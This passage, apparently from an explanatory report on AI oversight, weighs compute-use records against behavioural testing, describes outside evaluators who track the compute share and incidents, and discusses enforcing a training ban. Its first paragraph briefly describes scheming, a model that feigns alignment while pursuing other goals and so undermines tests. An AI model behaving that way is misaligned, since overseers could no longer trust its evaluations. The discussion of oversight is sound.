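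Tests can also fail because of the model being tested. Barak does not see significant scheming (pretending to be aligned while pursuing other goals) in current models, but warns that it would make alignment hard even to measure, because models are already quite aware of their situation. A record of chip use avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how a model behaves when tested, but it doesn't show whether the work succeeded.

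The outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to bring in would monitor figures such as the compute share, verify safety practices and report incidents. They could then check whether a rise in the share came with fewer incidents or better detection, but with only a few companies and constantly changing models, it would be hard to prove that one caused the other.

Even a rule based entirely on results would need records of compute. Lifland gives the example of a ban on training models above a certain size until the required safeguards are in place. To enforce the ban on a company, an auditor has to confirm that none of its data centres is running such training, which requires knowing how the company is using all of its chips.
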